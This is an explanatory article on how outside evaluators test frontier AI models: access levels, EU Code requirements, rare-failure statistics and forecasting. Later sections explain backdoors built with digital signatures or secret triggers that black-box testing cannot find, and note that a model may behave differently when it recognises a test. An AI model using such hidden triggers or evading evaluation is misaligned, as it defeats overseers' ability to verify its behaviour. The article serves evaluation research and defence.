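# Evaluating AI systems with restricted access and few independent sources of evidence

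## What can an outside evaluator see?

External evaluation of an AI system is testing by people who neither built the system nor work for the company that did. Most of these systems are large language models, which a developer trains on a very large body of text and then trains further to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks on a computer. A handful of companies build the most capable ones, called "frontier" models, and keep most of the details private. Outside evaluators therefore work with what the company provides, usually an interface for sending questions and reading answers, some documents, and a few days for testing.

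In 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got only four business days, or six calendar days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute also had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

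If an outside team with restricted access finds nothing alarming, it has learned something about how the model answered its questions during the test period. It still has to rely on the company to tell it whether customers will get the same version, what went into the training data, and what the company's own testers found. The company might not share any of this.

### Who evaluates, and what for

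Some evaluators work for governments. The UK's institute, AISI, gives priority to misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, and systems that act on their own. Nine countries and the European Union coordinate such work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

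Nonprofits do much of the published testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well models carry out tasks autonomously. It takes no payment for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free usage. Commercial firms are newer to the work. Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators objected to this sort of tie in an open letter.

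*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observes that academics have historically mostly studied models whose weights and data anyone can inspect. Their methods therefore often assume access that the makers of closed models do not give. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

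Some evaluators test capabilities. They try to find the most a system can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Others study behavioural tendencies ("propensities"), such as whether a system lies about its work or acts outside its instructions when nobody has prompted it to misbehave. Others test safeguards, to see whether the refusals and filters a developer uses to stop malicious users still work when someone seriously tries to get round them.

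Testing a model's capabilities and testing its safeguards require different versions of the model. If the model refuses every question about pathogens, a capability tester learns nothing about its knowledge of them. Capability testers therefore ask for a *helpful-only* model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Safeguard testers need the version that refuses, with all its filters switched on.

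The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement in-house expertise, "where appropriate". Confirming a claim is a narrower task than looking for what the developer missed, although an assessor using an independent method could do some of both.

### Black box, grey box, white box

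The vocabulary for access comes from software security, and Casper and colleagues adapted it to AI audits.

With **black-box access**, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. How much the evaluator can learn depends on what the developer counts as an output. The evaluator may or may not see the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before their answer and that companies often hide from ordinary users. Charnock and colleagues also count as black-box access the use of a helpful-only model, copies of the model saved at earlier points in training, and the ability to turn off the *classifiers*, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. An evaluator with all of these can usually tell whether a model is refusing to do something or is unable to do it. But the evaluator still doesn't know how the model behaves on inputs that nobody tried. There are far too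 many possible prompts to test them all, and a model could have a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable at finding backdoors and other failures that typical test sets miss.

**Grey-box access** is black-box access plus some internal signals, commonly log-probabilities. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a score for every token it might write next, and the log-probabilities are those scores. To find out how likely the model is to begin its answer to a certain question with "Yes", an evaluator who sees only the model's answers has to ask many times and count, but one who sees log-probabilities needs only one query. Other grey-box signals include the classifiers' outputs and some of the model's *activations*, the intermediate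 numbers it computes while processing an input. These signals don't explain why the model gave "Yes" the score it did unless they include the relevant part of the computation. The developer chooses which signals to share, so grey-box access can range from one number per token to nearly all the internal signals.

**White-box access** is full access to the weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune. The weights are the numbers that make up the model and that training adjusts. Gradients measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output, so an evaluator can calculate which edits to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, while a black-box tester has to guess. Evaluators can also search the activations for internal patterns that accompany, say, a false statement. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can bring out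 abilities that ordinary prompting does not. But the weights don't include a list of the training data, so an evaluator may not be able to tell whether a model that scores well on a test had already seen the questions. According to Casper and colleagues' summary of which technique needs which access, white-box access alone does not permit an evaluation of the training data or the developer's methods.

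**Contextual information** is what the developer tells or shows the evaluator about training, deployment, safeguards and internal test results. Casper and colleagues call access to this information "outside-the-box" access. It can include source code, documentation, datasets or a conversation with an engineer. Good contextual information lets an evaluator aim tests at likely weak points and trace a fault back to the decision that caused it. But the evaluator often can't tell whether the information is complete. For example, a summary of internal tests might leave out the worst run.

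The boundaries between these categories vary somewhat from paper to paper. Casper and colleagues say fine-tuning needs white-box access, or something close to it. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, and reserve the white-box label for fine-tuning in which the evaluator also chooses the mathematical objective. The practical reason for the difference is that a developer can offer fine-tuning as a service, so that the evaluator supplies the examples and the weights never leave the company's servers. Casper and colleagues call the general version of this idea "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy it. Two reports that claim "grey-box access" may therefore describe quite different permissions, so a careful reader will check which permissions each report lists.

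### Three levels, and what the EU Code requires

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three aspects: model access, model information and time. They sort information by topic (training data, deployment configuration, internal evaluations, safety mitigations) and grade the disclosure on each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal evaluations, a minimal disclosure consists of bare assertions, such as a yes or no to whether any in-house result conflicts with the evaluator's. A substantial disclosure adds the method, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and a comprehensive one consists of the full reports and transcripts.

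The three aspects interact. Extensive documentation is of little use to a team that has four days to read it. Log-probabilities help a team that is short of time because they reduce the number of samples it needs. But more of one aspect can't always make up for less of another. For example, a backdoor is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the entire training set.

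From these pieces Charnock and colleagues build three access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries; training checkpoints; helpful-only version; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control of sampling; log-probabilities; classifier responses | Full activations, gradients and raw scores; fine-tuning with a custom objective; direct access to classifiers |
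| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tools; topics left out of or included in training; assertions about internal tests; safeguards and their performance | Sampling settings and tool configuration; detailed description of internal test methods | Breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts; classifier thresholds; design of the software around the model |
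| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates, or models of low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that hinge on the result |
| Standard in the EU Code, as Charnock and colleagues read it | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

AL1 is labelled "black-box model access and minimal information", but it includes more than the label suggests. Evaluators at this level get 20 business days of access and performance figures for the safeguards, which the same taxonomy elsewhere grades as substantial. SecureBio had a fifth of that time with Astra, so its access fell short of even this lowest level. AL2 combines separate precedents. For example, one company has at some point offered fine-tuning and another has let outsiders adjust sampling, but this doesn't show that any single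 evaluator has had everything AL2 includes. For AL3, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model when they wrote in January 2026. They worked from public information, so private arrangements could have gone further.

The bottom row of the table needs checking against the text of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of that chapter call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the Code commits to having qualified, independent external evaluators test its most capable models. It can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it searched early and found nobody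 qualified. In the second case, it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. "Independent" here means that the evaluators have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach their conclusions free of its control. It is not obvious from that definition whether a fee and a joint business group would count as dependence.

Signatories to the Code promise evaluation teams "adequate access", "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" (the raw scores from which log-probabilities come), chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. Charnock and colleagues describe this as "appropriate" access. The difference matters because the drafters defined "appropriate" in the glossary but left "adequate" undefined. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice,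 the state of the art or something more innovative. The drafters also defined "including" to mean that the items that follow are a minimum, not a complete list.

Under these definitions, the minimum includes activations and gradients wherever they are appropriate, but AL1 includes neither. Signatories must also use at least state-of-the-art techniques to elicit a model's capabilities. One example given is fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues' scheme includes only at AL2. In the recitals, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. AL1 therefore seems defensible as a minimum for a minor update or a low-risk model, which is roughly the use Charnock and colleagues suggest, but questionable for anything else. They concede that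 the Code is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a period "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", though Charnock and colleagues in places call it a requirement. Signatories promise more generally to allow enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The same appendix covers computing budgets, engineering support, and information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results. Signatories also agree not to store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, since a developer who keeps the questions could train the next model on them.

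After a model's release, the Code still requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. Signatories must also report to the EU's AI Office what access their external evaluators had before release, or have the evaluators describe it themselves. The regulator will then know how much access an outside result was based on, but the public may not, because companies only have to publish a summary, and only to the extent necessary for dealing with the risk.

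Evaluators have set out their own terms in AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the central condition is enough technical access to assess the specific characteristic being tested. This is sensible because a test of refusals and a test of hidden knowledge need different kinds of access. Under the standard, evaluators should also receive, where relevant, the system prompt, information about the training process and data, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

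Under both AEF-1 and the Code, evaluators often need at least 20 business days. AEF-1 also includes a list of questions about the conditions of the evaluation and conflicts of interest. The public learned about the four days with Astra because SecureBio published its answers to these questions. SecureBio now bases its own principles for every assessment on AEF-1. The standard is limited because a developer can decline to meet it even when the evaluator has adopted it. The evaluator can then disclose the shortfall.

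### Why developers hold back

Companies have some good reasons to restrict access. A model's internals are trade secrets, and even limited access can reveal them. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone. Evaluators who move between companies can also carry know-how with them unintentionally. Lending out a helpful-only model is dangerous, and a list of prompts that defeat a company's filters is as useful to an attacker as to the company. Access also takes staff time, since somebody has to set up the accounts, answer questions and watch the logs, often in the weeks before a launch when the same people are busiest. Charnock and colleagues consider all these problems and judge that companies can probably manage them with remote interfaces, confidentiality agreements and practices borrowed from banking or pharmaceutical inspection. This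 is an argument from analogy, but those industries do show that inspectors can handle secrets.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, gave NPR a blunter explanation. He said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can nearly dictate terms. Both explanations can be true, since a company with a real security concern and no obligation to grant access will tend to restrict it.

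### From no contact to a desk in the building

Arrangements vary a great deal. METR's public list of model evaluations has fifteen entries from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR marks three of them "No company involvement". All three concern models from Chinese developers; the latest, on DeepSeek and Qwen, dates from June 2025. An evaluator working this way has no obligations to the company and can test for as long as it likes, but it starts after release and has nobody at the company to ask. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so an evaluator with no contact with the company can still have white-box access to them, though with almost no contextual information.

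The partnerships on the list are closer to SecureBio's situation with Astra because they involve early access to an unreleased model, on a schedule and terms that the developer has agreed to.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic went much further, giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

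Employee-level access is hard to place on the AL1 to AL3 scale. It mostly gave METR contextual information of a kind the scale barely covers, through people it could question and internal tools it could search. Whether it also counts as white-box access depends on what those tools can do, and an exception for architecture is hard to reconcile with full access to a model's internals.

Employee-like access is rare. Infobae reports that Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers and that METR was the only organisation on the top tier in mid-October, although Anthropic had promised Accenture employee-like access in September. Evaluators on the middle tier get more information than those below them and can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio is on the lowest tier, where it carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

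## How much can be learned from queries alone?

An evaluator with black-box access has only a list of inputs and the model's outputs. The evaluator can use these to estimate how often a behavior occurs, or can search for an input that produces the behavior at all. Estimation is easier because the mathematics is well established and the errors are known.

### Estimating a rate

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model gives dangerous medical advice. It sends n queries, marks each answer as a failure or not, and divides the failures by n. Call the true rate p and the measured rate p̂. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the two differ by more than a chosen margin t:

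P(|p̂ − p| > t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2t²) ≈ 3.689 / (2t²)

A margin of one percentage point (t = 0.01) requires 18,445 queries. The number of queries is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin of half a point requires four times as many, and a tenth of a point requires about 1.84 million.

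Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true rate is, so its figure of 18,445 queries is cautious. The usual textbook approximation takes the rate into account and gives 9,604 queries for a rate near 50%, but only about 750 for a rate near 2%. These numbers are manageable for short questions. If each test is an hour of a model working on a computer, however, 18,445 tests take about two years of running time, although the evaluator can run many at once if the developer allows it.

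### When nothing goes wrong

Safety tests often end with no failures at all. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent queries all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still fits a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, if 10,000 queries produce no failures, we can say with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. If customers then use the model 100 million times, a failure rate of 0.03% would produce about 30,000 failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use.

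The true rate may be far below the ceiling, or zero. The "95%" means that if the rate were above 0.03%, 10,000 queries without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.03%, because that chance would also depend on how likely the evaluator thought various rates were before testing. A single failure among the 10,000 queries would raise the ceiling to about 0.047%. Lowering the ceiling to one expected failure in 100 million uses would take about 300 million queries without a failure.

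Rearranging the same formula gives the number of queries needed to catch a behaviour of a given rarity. In the single-author preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 queries, an evaluator needs 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

These numbers hold only if the evaluator recognises every failure and the 10,000 queries are separate. If the person or program marking the answers notices only half of the failures, the ceiling doubles. An evaluator might instead write 100 prompts and ask each one 100 times. If the model either always or never fails on a given prompt, the evaluator has tested only 100 situations, and the ceiling is about 3%.

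### Do the test queries resemble real ones?

A ceiling of 0.03% applies to queries drawn in the same way as the test queries. It applies to customers' queries only if the test queries are a random sample of what customers will send. Outside evaluators seldom have such a sample, because the developer holds the records of past conversations. Instead, the evaluators write their own prompts or have another model write them.

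Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers tested on a dataset with hardly any snow. On nearly every trip, a buyer in a snowy region drives in conditions that the test barely covered. For a language model, the equivalent might be a group of users who write mostly in abusive language, when the test set contains almost none.

Even a modest mismatch between test queries and real ones can spoil the result. Suppose some situation makes up one in a million test queries but one in a hundred real ones, and the model always fails in it. A test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of including that situation. The evaluator will almost certainly report a ceiling of 0.03% when the real failure rate is 1%, or a million failures in 100 million uses.

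Better analysis of the same answers can't fix this. Srivastava compares an unsafe model of this kind with a safe one that behaves identically everywhere else. Whatever method the evaluator uses, for at least one of the two models its estimate of the real failure rate will be wrong by an average of at least

(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

where ε is the situation's share of test queries, δ its share of real ones, L how much worse the unsafe model does in it, and m the number of queries. With the numbers above, the error is at least a quarter of a percentage point, about eight times the ceiling that the evaluator reported. The proof is simple at heart: unless a test query happens to hit the situation, the two models produce the same answers, and no calculation can separate them.

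Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewrites of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator who tests one phrasing therefore learns little about the others. If the model can tell test prompts from real ones, the evaluator can't assume that its answers in testing represent its behavior in real use.

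A developer is better placed because it can draw on its own records. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, an OpenAI method that estimates how often undesired behaviour occurs in conversations like those of real users. The rule of three applies to this method too, so it can't estimate the rate precisely once a behaviour is rare enough. Past conversations also can't include new uses that people later find for the model.

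### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A clean result contains more information than the rule of three uses. Most models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refused a request once may give a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models without using a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. For each request, they took one answer in which the model picked its most probable token at every step, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

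| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one try but differ by ten points after 10,000 tries. These figures may be too high, because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one "harmful" answer in 10,000 tries, even if every answer were safe. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes considerably fewer errors than that, at least on Olmo's answers, so the larger figures are probably mostly real.

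Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, based a forecasting method on this randomness. For each query, they measure an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. Two queries may both get safe answers in a test, but if one has an elicitation probability of one in a hundred and the other one in a billion, the first is much more likely to produce the behaviour later.

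Jones and colleagues then rank the queries by probability and look only at the top of the ranking. In a set of 1,000 queries, the tenth highest probability marks the top 1%, and the highest marks roughly the top 0.1%. A deployment with 100,000 queries will include queries from roughly the top 0.001%, which a test of 1,000 can't show directly, so they extrapolate.

As an invented example, suppose the top 1% of queries starts at a 10⁻⁶ probability of working and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 then shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten, to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%, even though no query in the test had much more than a 0.01% chance of working.

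In the notation of the paper, each elicitation probability p becomes a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, the assumption is that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

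The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many samples follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail forms a straight line on this plot. They justify this choice by analogy with how a model's error falls during training. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends on whether it predicts well.

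In one study, researchers had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They measured how likely four Claude models were to respond to each query with a particular harmful sentence, then used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. For the misuse topics, this rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000.

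The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumes all the scores follow a bell curve, was off by a factor of about 250. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of this kind are usually good but occasionally useless, and an evaluator can't tell which from the forecast alone. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so its errors at least lean towards caution.

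Jones and colleagues also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one answer in a deployment is harmful. This risk can be high even if each query is fairly safe. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Most of these results required more than black-box access, because Jones and colleagues obtained the probability of a particular sentence from the model's log-probabilities. They also tested the method using only outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. They correctly predicted 75% of the time that the highest elicitation probability would pass 50%. But with 100 answers per query, an evaluator can't distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a billion, because the estimate will nearly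 always be zero in both cases. A black-box evaluator can therefore use the method mainly for behaviours that are already fairly easy to elicit.

The forecast can also go wrong because it relies on only ten data points, so a different random set of test queries can change the line's slope. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold extrapolation. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the method has the same problem as the snowless dataset. The forecast doesn't account for attackers who change their approach as they learn what works.

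### The 2026 successors

Several groups have since tried to measure rare behaviour more efficiently or more directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the method of Jones and colleagues, which is suited to predicting when rare failures will start to appear as use grows, from methods that aim to estimate the probability of one specified event precisely.

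Angell and colleagues do the second with *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, collect harmful answers from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. An answer that the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to write counts as a hundredth. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) had already found that importance sampling also beats one way of extrapolating from a model's internal scores, at least on small models. Evaluators who see only outputs can't use Angell and colleagues' method because it requires access to the activations.

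Eshra and colleagues use only black-box access to the model under test. They generate prompts from random numbers using a second, open model, send them to the model under test, score how severe each answer is, and keep the prompts with the most severe answers, say the top tenth. Then they make small changes to the random numbers behind those prompts, keep only the changes that leave the answers at least as severe, and repeat. Each round reaches answers that are ten times rarer. If 5% of the prompts produce answers above the danger threshold after three rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005%. Plain sampling would need about 60,000 queries for a good chance of seeing one such answer. Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200.

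They applied this to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and looked for answers that were far too long and, in the open models, answers that got stuck repeating themselves. Both behaviours come in degrees, which the method requires because an all-or-nothing behaviour has no "most severe tenth" to keep. The prompts are also generated from a formula and need not resemble what customers type. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

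*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a further option for developers, which is to fine-tune AI agents so that a forecast from a small set of tasks more closely matches their worst results on a large set. This would make an outside evaluator's job easier, but only if the developer had chosen to do it beforehand.

### Averages and worst cases

Every method so far estimates how common a behaviour is in some population of queries, but some safety requirements don't concern a population. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe both kinds of requirement. One of their examples of a rate requirement is that a system should select people from two groups at nearly the same rate. A maximum-loss requirement is that the loss must stay below a limit even for the worst input in a set. An auditor can check the first with a random sample, but checking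 the second requires finding the worst input, which a random sample would include only by luck.

Evaluators therefore search for failures. Red teams, people or programs that try to make a model misbehave, start from prompts that nearly work and improve them. This finds failures far faster than random sampling, but Eshra and colleagues note that the searcher no longer knows how probable the failures are. If 40 of a red team's 1,000 prompts succeed, the team's success rate is 4%, but the share of customers' prompts that would succeed could be almost anything. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

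A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. A model might behave perfectly unless the prompt contains one particular string of 20 lower-case letters, in which case it does whatever the user asks. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ (26²⁰) such strings, and an evaluator that tried a billion every second would need around 600 billion years to get through them all. A million failed attempts would leave almost all of them untested.

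By the rule of three, ten thousand queries without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 0.03%. That estimate is correct, since no customer will accidentally type the string that triggers a failure. But it isn't useful for judging the danger, which comes from anyone who knows the string and can make the system fail every time.

Choosing queries cleverly helps only if the model's answers show when the evaluator is getting closer to a trigger. If a string with 15 correct letters made the model a little less likely to refuse, an evaluator could keep the change and work towards the full string. A model that responds only to an exact match provides no such hints. Srivastava proves a version of this for evaluators who choose each query using all the earlier answers. If the triggering inputs are scattered at random and make up a fraction ε of all inputs, then m queries have at most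 an m × ε chance of hitting one. This result isn't very alarming by itself, because randomly scattered triggers will be just as rare in real use, but it becomes a practical problem when somebody knows which inputs they are.

A failed search is still evidence of how much effort an attack would take. If a skilled team spends two weeks trying to break a model's safeguards and fails, attackers with similar skills, tools and time will probably struggle too. This is useful for assessing an ordinary misuse risk, but it doesn't measure what a better team would find, or what the same team would have found in a third week.

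Cen and Alur's statistics lead to the same conclusion. In a hypothesis test, the auditor starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, enough failures can overturn that presumption, but a clean result doesn't confirm it. The auditor can instead presume that the system doesn't comply. This works well for a rate requirement, since 10,000 clean queries are enough to reject the claim that the failure rate is above 0.03%. But for a maximum-loss requirement, no realistic number of clean queries is enough without further assumptions about the model, because a single untested input could violate the requirement.

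### Backdoors that no test can find

Someone could in principle find the 20-letter string by trying an enormous number of inputs, or through a leak. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that is even harder to find.

Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the finished classifier on its own data and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a mechanism that lets it get any application approved by altering the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

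The construction uses a *digital signature*, the tool used to verify that a software update comes from its maker. Whoever holds a secret key can produce a valid signature for any message. Anyone else can check a signature but can't forge one in a feasible amount of time. The backdoored classifier contains the checking procedure. If certain details of an input form a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the key holder wants. Otherwise it answers exactly as the honest classifier would. To find an input on which the two classifiers differ, an evaluator would have to forge a signature. Even seeing some working examples wouldn't enable the evaluator to make a new one.

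The result assumes that the trainer is malicious and competent, and that the evaluator's computing power is limited, as is standard in modern cryptography. The proofs also concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who can read every weight, but only for particular simple training methods, very unlike those companies use to train large language models. Their signature-based backdoors, the ones that matter for black-box testing, work for any classifier and survive ordinary further training.

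Srivastava extends the idea to the case where someone controls the inputs after release. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves when a certain function of the second part equals the first. The function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Whoever holds the secret can make every real input match, so the model always misbehaves in use, while an evaluator's inputs practically never match. This fails if the evaluator can compute the function, because it could then pick any second part, compute the first and trigger the misbehaviour immediately. The result also requires an accomplice to supply matching inputs, so it describes sabotage and has little to do with ordinary faults.

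Kaneko's October 2026 preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrows the threat. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on corrupted training examples, which is how most backdoors in language model research work. Such an attacker relies on the training process to teach the model the rule for which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same process and learn the same rule. If a rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the model can't learn it from the examples either.

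Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The proof does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, so it does not apply to the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

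None of this helps an evaluator who can only send queries. Kaneko's defender has white-box access and inputs labeled by whether they trigger the backdoor, while an outside tester trying to learn whether a backdoor exists has neither. How worrying the impossibility results are depends on whom one suspects. A signature checker is very unlikely to end up in a model by accident, but a developer acting in bad faith, or an employee with control over the weights, could in principle insert something similar, and queries can't rule that out.

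### What queries prove well

Queries can show almost conclusively that a behaviour exists. If a model has written working instructions for breaking into a network even once, it is able to do so, regardless of whether the prompt was typical or how many clean answers came before. Cen and Alur argue that this kind of evidence is also unusually easy to attribute to the system, because an answer comes from the trained model itself. Training data and training methods are only suggestive, since the same data can produce models that behave quite differently.

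To make such a finding useful to others, the evaluator has to record the exact prompt, model version and sampling settings, and should also report the number of attempts. A harmful answer on the first try and a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries both prove that the model can produce it, but they call for different responses. The number also helps a developer check the result. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the developer needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing one again, so ten attempts without a harmful answer are no reason to dismiss the report.

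## Is the system being tested the one that people use?

Recording the model version next to a harmful answer helps only if the version name refers to a system that stays the same, and often it doesn't. A name such as "Claude Sonnet 4" covers everything that turns a customer's question into an answer, and the company can change most of that without changing the name.

The released model may have different weights from the one tested. Developers can test one training checkpoint and release another, or they can *quantize* the model, storing each weight less precisely so that it needs less memory and costs less to run. The system prompt can also change overnight. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or a bad update changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. A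 service may also route requests to different models or machines. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

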